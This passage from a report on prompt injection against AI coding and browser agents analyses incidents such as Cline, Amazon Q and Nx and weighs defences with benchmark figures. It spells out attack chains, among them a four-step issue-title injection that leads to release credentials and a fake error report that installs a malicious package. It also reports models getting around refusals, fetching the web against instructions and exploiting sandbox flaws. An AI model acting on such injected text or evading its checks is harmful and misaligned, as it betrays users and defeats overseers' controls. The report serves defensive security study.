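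The distinction may not matter much to someone defending a company. A criminal who registered the same name could have run harmful code on the same computers, without having to disguise an instruction or get past a model trained to resist one. The study doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing. It reaches the third level but doesn't show a loss.

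### Losses in developer tools

Attackers have stolen keys from developers and published harmful versions of their tools. In most of these cases, they either didn't use prompt injection or used it after breaking in by other means.

In July 2025 an attacker put malicious code into the extension that adds Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, to the editor Visual Studio Code. The code contained a prompt that told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker used an access token with excessive permissions in Amazon's build system to get the code into an official release, version 1.84.0. Amazon said that a syntax error prevented the code from running and that no customer's resources were affected. The company replaced the release with version 1.85.0.

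The prompt would have done the damage, but it wasn't how the attacker got in. Someone who can change an official release can also add ordinary code that deletes files, without relying on a model. The attacker may have used a prompt to embarrass Amazon, or to hide the harmful step from scanners that look for suspicious code. By Amazon's account, the text reached users' computers but not a model, so the case stays at the first level.

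On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool that developers download about four million times a week. On installation, a script ran that looked for an AI coding tool on the computer and, if it found one, asked it to search for files likely to contain secrets. The attackers obtained real keys, so the loss is confirmed. The script already had the developer's permissions and could have searched the files itself, so the AI tool saved the attackers some programming, although Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* presents the theft as the story of an agent that read everyone's keys.

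In July 2026, attackers compromised npm packages from AsyncAPI, an open-source project, without using an AI model. Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) traces five malicious package versions to a badly configured build workflow, which ran code from an outsider's proposed change before the project had accepted it. Microsoft advised anyone who had loaded the affected versions to replace every credential accessible from that environment. Nutrient gives much the same advice to anyone who ran the fake diagnostic. A stolen key is just as useful to a thief however it was taken, so the number of stolen keys doesn't show how many prompt injections succeeded.

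The case in which injected text seems to have mattered most is that of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's developers used Claude to sort the problem reports, called issues, that users posted on GitHub. Anyone could open an issue, its title went into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands in Cline's automated build system. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to turn this into an attack on Cline's releases:

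1. The attacker opens an issue with an instruction in its title.
2. Claude follows the instruction and runs the attacker's code in the build system.
3. That code plants files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release process also draws on.
4. When the release process next runs, it loads those files and exposes the credentials for publishing Cline.

Cline removed the vulnerable workflow soon after Khan's post, but a publishing token remained valid. On 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line package, with an added step that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. The version was available for about eight hours, and people or automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository, and that someone else found his test and used the method on the real repository.

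If Khan is right, this attack went all the way from an attacker's text to unwanted software on other people's machines, so it reaches the fourth level. The harm was mild for an attack of this kind, since OpenClaw is a genuine program that many people install on purpose, and 4,000 downloads doesn't mean 4,000 developers were affected. But whoever had the token could have published a program that stole keys.

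According to Khan, the prompt injection happened once, inside Cline's build system, and a poisoned package carried its effects to the developers who installed that version. No model on their own computers had to read anything hostile. An attacker who fools one agent with access to a popular tool's releases can therefore reach far more people than one who sends fake error reports to individual developers.

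| Case | How the attacker got in | Part played by injected text | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrient, June 2026 | Public key for error reports | The main method | Text read |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Token in the build system | Meant to do the damage | Text found |
| Nx, August 2025 | Poisoned package | Helped search for keys | Loss confirmed, mainly through the package |
| Cline, February 2026 | Issue title, then a stolen token | The first step, according to Khan | Loss confirmed |
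| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | Badly configured build workflow | None reported | Does not apply |

### Why successful attacks may stay hidden

One well-supported loss is a small number, but not every victim would know what had happened or tell the public about it. A rough formula shows how much this could matter:

public cases = successful attacks × P(noticed) × P(traced to the text) × P(published)

If the three probabilities were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, which are invented values, their product would be 0.02, and we would expect about one public case for every 50 successful attacks. The fake diagnostic in Nutrient's alerts would probably have lowered the first probability, because it showed victims a message that everything was fine. Tracing a stolen key to an error report is also difficult weeks later, especially if nobody kept a record of what the agent read.

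The formula doesn't show that there have been 50 attacks, or even two. A thief has to use or sell stolen keys to profit from them, and investigators who find the same package on several victims' computers can use it to trace the attack. The alerts at Nutrient were conspicuous enough that an engineer noticed them within a day, even though nothing had gone wrong. If criminals had been sending them to thousands of companies for months, more engineers would presumably have reported similar alerts.

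Companies can search their own records for some of the missing evidence, using the package names, server address and tools that Nutrient published. A match in a developer's command history would show that the package had run, while a match only in the error reports would show just that somebody had sent the text.

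## Defences and how well they work

The fake alerts at Nutrient failed because an engineer was suspicious and his agent refused to run the package. A company can't count on either. Up to eight barriers can stand between an attacker's text and a loss. Some are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code applies the same rule every time, for example by limiting an agent to a list of approved sites. Others rely on a language model's judgement, which may be wrong during a real attack.

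Google uses both kinds for its Chrome agent, which lets Gemini browse and act for the user. The design Parker describes has a version of nearly every barrier, but the agent works in the user's own logged-in browser instead of a sandbox.

### Filtering at the source

The earliest place to stop an attack is the service that holds the outside text. The service can filter that text, but Sentry's filter blocks only one known piece of text, so a new wording gets past it. A service can also limit how much text it passes on. Google advises websites that offer tools to agents through WebMCP to keep each tool's output under 1,500 characters. Google (2026) also advises developers of browser agents to reject any response over a set limit, because more outside text gives an attacker more opportunity.

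Withholding logs longer than 1,500 characters does no harm until the agent needs one. It also gives little protection against prompt injection, since 1,500 characters is about 240 words and an instruction to install a package needs perhaps 20.

Removing invisible text and formatting, as Sentry's MCP server could, is more useful. It damages a few real reports, such as those from a program that mishandles headings.

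### Marking untrusted text

The agent's software can mark a stranger's words before adding them to the model's input, and tell the model to treat them as data. Engineers call this spotlighting. Google compares two ways of doing it:

- Delimiting puts the text between tags. It is cheap and easy for developers to read, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can make the quotation seem to end early, as three backticks can in a Console Insights prompt.
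- Base64 encoding rewrites every three bytes of the text as four plain characters. An attacker can no longer insert a recognisable closing tag, but the text takes up about a third more space.

Google rates encoding as appropriate for high risk, which seems generous. The model has to decode the text to use it, which exposes it to the same instruction. Encoding prevents an attacker from faking the prompt's structure but not from writing a persuasive sentence. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the style of a text usually outweighed the official markers around it.

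Marking text also makes agents less useful, because people sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document. A developer who asks an agent to set up a project expects it to read the README and run the commands there. The agent can't do this if it never acts on marked text, but if it may act on some of it, the model has to decide which commands are acceptable.

### Training the model to resist

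OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write injections and trains its models to resist them while still finishing the user's task. Google trains Gemini on known attacks. Users notice little of this training unless it makes the model treat harmless text as suspicious.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections in the company's own automated tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Those tests also use GPT-Red, so attacks from outside the company are a better check. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, has collected such attacks through public competitions. Anthropic and OpenAI use its collection to estimate how often an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts.

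| Model | Attacks in the set | Safeguards outside the model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,130 | Off | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | Whatever the public service applies | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | Not stated | 27.0% |

The results for the smaller set come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and those for the larger set from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger set, which is probably harder, so the 2.0% and the 8.5% don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra. Both companies have kept working. In September Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the Gray Swan test, and in November it released another pair, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

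The published figures for Gemini are less helpful. VentureBeat reported that Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave relative improvements but no absolute attack success rates. Chen and colleagues found a 92.9% attack success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro within 64 attempts, but that figure doesn't account for the defences that Chrome adds.

A more capable model isn't necessarily less vulnerable to prompt injection. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. They succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. A developer who switches models to get better code may therefore raise or lower the risk by a factor of ten or more.

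The Gray Swan figures come from a fixed collection of attacks, but a real attacker can write new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Anthropic runs tests in which the attacker learns from failures. It argues that these overstate the danger, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system and risk detection with every attempt. That argument is good when the target is a company's private agent, but weaker for Claude Code or Chrome, because an attacker can install a copy and practise on it for as long as they like.

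### Classifiers that look for injections

An injection classifier is a separate model that checks whether incoming text was written to manipulate an AI. Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees and blocks actions based on content it has flagged. It runs alongside Gemini's planning, so it needn't add much delay. Google tells agent builders to scan the descriptions of a website's tools as well as their output, because a hostile site can hide instructions in a tool's name or description.

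Anthropic calls its version probes. They inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For browser agents and Claude Code, Anthropic also offers "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that can block the model's actions. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, show how much these additions help:

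| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards added | Scenarios with a success, safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Probes | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 200 | Probes | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | Auto mode | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The coding attacker had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models, so somebody working directly against Opus 5 might have done better.

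The success rate per attempt does not show how many scenarios are vulnerable. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, but the attacker eventually got through in about a third of the scenarios. In the screen test, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of the successes, about 15, came from one of the 14 scenarios. An organisation whose set-up resembles that scenario has a serious problem, and the results from the other 13 have little relevance to it.

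Classifiers have improved a good deal. According to Anthropic, when an attacker had 100 attempts per environment against Opus 4.5, the older safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Some results from early 2026 were still poor. VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt, attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

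Classifiers that screen for prompt injection are weak against malicious text that looks ordinary. A fake error report with a suggested fix contains no obvious sign of manipulation, and a classifier strict enough to block it would also block many real reports. It might also block an article about prompt injection that a security researcher wants summarised.

### Checking each action

A checker that looks at the agent's actions doesn't need to recognise the attacker's text. Chrome's is called the User Alignment Critic:

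1. Gemini's planning model reads the page and proposes an action, such as clicking a button.
2. The critic, a second model built with Gemini, receives a basic description of that action and judges whether it serves the user's goal. It sees none of the page's unfiltered content.
3. If the action doesn't fit, the critic vetoes it and gives the planner feedback.
4. The planner tries something else. After repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

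The critic never reads the page, so a comment hidden there can't give it instructions directly. This should work well against an attack like the one on Comet, since opening the user's mail has nothing to do with summarising a Reddit thread. However, the design adds work for every action, and the critic may block a sensible step because it can't see the reason for it on the page.

The critic is much less useful against a fake remedy, because such a remedy fits the user's request. Google's guidance suggests that critics should also check whether an action includes unnecessary personal data, which would help with hostile forms but not with a malicious package.

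A veto also does little if the agent can get around it. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a feature called Auto-review has a second model assess certain commands before they run outside the sandbox. When OpenAI tested how its models respond to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the check. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempt. OpenAI was testing the models' persistence after a refusal, and an attacker's text urging them to continue could make this behaviour worse.

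### Planning before reading

Chrome's planner still reads the hostile page. A research design called CaMeL, which partly inspired the critic, prevents this. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that will find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
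2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns only the address and the name.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies security rules. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes, a rule can stop the document from going to a stranger.

The attacker can't add a step, because the planner wrote the whole program before either model opened the notes. Pant and colleagues exempt this kind of system from their argument that no model can be perfectly safe.

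On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for handling email. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write, and it doesn't cover false summaries, because the second model can still repeat whatever the attacker wrote.

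CaMeL's design is less suited to debugging. A coding agent often can't know what to do next until it has read the error, so it is hard to keep an attacker's text in the error from influencing the plan. A developer could have CaMeL fetch an error report, extract the file name and open that file, but an open-ended request to find out what is wrong and fix it would probably need either many more questions to the developer or a weaker security guarantee.

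### What a score of zero means

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode in July 2026, using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Willison, who quotes the result, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem.

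The true rate could still be above zero, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score in Shah's test. The same formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent, but about 4% if the ten runs of a scenario always turn out alike. The right limit is probably between the two, as the screen test suggests, since one scenario produced every success there. For Anthropic's browser result, which also had no successes, the limit is about 0.2% if all 1,290 attempts are independent, but 2.3% if each of the 129 scenarios counts only once.

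The 4% limit holds only for attacks like those in the test. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, August 2026) reported success rates of 60–80% in a small test of a targeted attack.

The blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that each version of the attack succeeded in three or four out of five runs. With three out of five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so 60% is not a reliable estimate, but the rate is clearly above zero. This doesn't contradict the commissioned test, because Trajectory Labs measured how auto mode handles a collection of scenarios, while the outside researcher looked for one attack that would get through, as a criminal would.

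### Limits on sites and tools

Limits, unlike the barriers described so far, are designed for cases where an attacker has already fooled the model. According to Parker, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each task: read-only origins, whose content Gemini may read, and read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. A separate gating function, which is never exposed to untrusted web content, determines which sites are relevant to the task. If a page contains a frame from an origin outside both sets, such as an advertisement, Gemini doesn't receive the frame's content.

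This limits both what an attacker can steal and where the data can go. An agent shopping for ingredients has no access to the user's mail unless the gating function marks the mail as relevant. Chrome also blocks web addresses that Gemini has written itself unless they are known and public. That should stop an attacker from getting Gemini to put private data into an invented address, as Tenable's attack on Gemini's browsing tool did.

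The first version tracked only the read-writable set, so users didn't initially get the full separation between reading and acting. Google said it would adjust the system once it saw how often the limits got in people's way. The main drawback for users is that a task such as planning a trip may turn out to need a site that nobody thought relevant at the start.

Origin limits don't help when the attacker's text and the private data are on the same site, as in Trail of Bits' Instagram test. They also don't cover programs outside the browser, such as the ones Gemini in Chrome used to delete cloud servers in Zenity's demonstration.

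Tools need limits too. WebMCP lets a website mark a tool as read-only or as consequential, to indicate when the agent should ask the user. Google tells agent builders to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly indicate otherwise. This works for honest websites, but a hostile website can label its tools falsely. Permissions set on the user's side, such as read-only access for an agent that reviews Cloudflare's logs, are more reliable.

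### Asking a person

Chrome asks the user for confirmation in three situations. The first is before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks or medical services, which ordinary code identifies by checking the address against a list. The second is before the agent signs in with Google's password manager, and Gemini has no direct access to the stored passwords. The third is before a purchase, a payment or a message, when the agent "will try to pause" for approval or ask the user to take over. This may not happen if the software fails to recognise that an action matters.

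OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask, and has tested them with and without it. The tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions in workplace software, not prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

When the agent does ask for permission, the user has to notice the problem. A user who gives permission before the agent has read anything, as with auto-connect, can't catch an injection. Later requests are more useful, but they interrupt the work, and a developer who approves dozens of harmless commands a day has little reason to study the next one. Since mid-August 2026 Claude Code has started in auto mode by default, so a classifier now makes most of these decisions. This may well be an improvement on an inattentive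 developer, but it also means that the same company's models do the work and approve it.

### Sandboxes without secrets or open network access

A sandbox limits what a running program can reach. For a coding agent, a good sandbox contains a copy of the project but no cloud keys, personal files or browser logins, and it blocks network connections except to a few approved addresses. An attacker who gets code to run there has little to steal and few places to send it.

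A technical limit on what a model can do holds even when the model misbehaves. During Anthropic's internal use of Opus 5, a near-final version fetched a web page with a command-line program although its instructions forbade this. An earlier version used a known trick to try to reach the web from inside a sandbox, but failed because the sandbox didn't have the flaw the trick required. Neither case involved an attacker, but both show the difference between telling a model not to do something and making it impossible.

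Sandboxes can have flaws. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low-severity. The addresses a sandbox lets an agent reach are a more common weakness. A coding agent usually needs access to a public package registry, where anyone can publish a malicious package. If the agent can also write to a public code repository, it can post stolen data there, much as Comet posted a login code on Reddit.

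Sandboxes are inconvenient. Someone has to build the sandbox and keep it up to date, and some faults appear only with live data or real accounts. Developers are then tempted to add a key or allow access to one more address, and each exception restores some of what an attacker could do without the sandbox. Even so, wunderwuzzi argues that auto mode is no substitute for isolation, and the evidence supports that. Even a classifier that is right 99% of the time lets some attacks through, and those attacks can't leak a key from a sandbox that doesn't contain it.

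### A fake error report against all eight

Suppose a company receives a fake Sentry report like Tenet's, but with a package that copies access keys, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors.

1. **Filtering at the source:** Sentry's filter knows one earlier text, so a reworded report gets through. Removing headings would make the "Resolution" less convincing.
2. **Marking:** The agent's software can label the report as a stranger's text. The model now has a reason for suspicion, but it still reads the recommendation.
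3. **Training:** The result depends heavily on the model, as it did in Shah's tests with cloud logs.
4. **Injection classifier:** It may recognise the false section. The better the report imitates a real one, the less there is to recognise.
5. **Action checker:** The proposed command fits the request to fix errors. To see the danger, the checker would have to look up who published the package and when.
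6. **Limits:** Origin sets don't apply to a command line. A list of approved packages would stop the attack here, and so would an agent that can read reports but not run commands.
7. **Human approval:** The developer may click "allow", since running diagnostics is part of the job.

Some invented odds show what these layers add up to. An earlier estimate was that agents might read a fake report at about 5% of the 2,388 organisations Tenet found, or 119. Suppose the filter and the limits do nothing. The model follows the text 5% of the time, the injection classifier misses 30% of such attacks, and the action checker and the developer each approve half of what reaches them:

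119 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.45

If the barriers fail independently, the attacker would probably get nothing. But a report good enough to fool the agent may also fool the classifier, the checker and the developer. If it always did, the answer would be 119 × 0.05, or about six organisations.

At those six, how much is lost depends on the sandbox. Without one, the package sends the developer's keys to the attacker within seconds. In a sandbox with no keys and no route to the attacker's server, the package still runs but has nothing to steal. The attacker could still try to get a malicious change into the agent's proposed fix, and a colleague would have to catch it in review.
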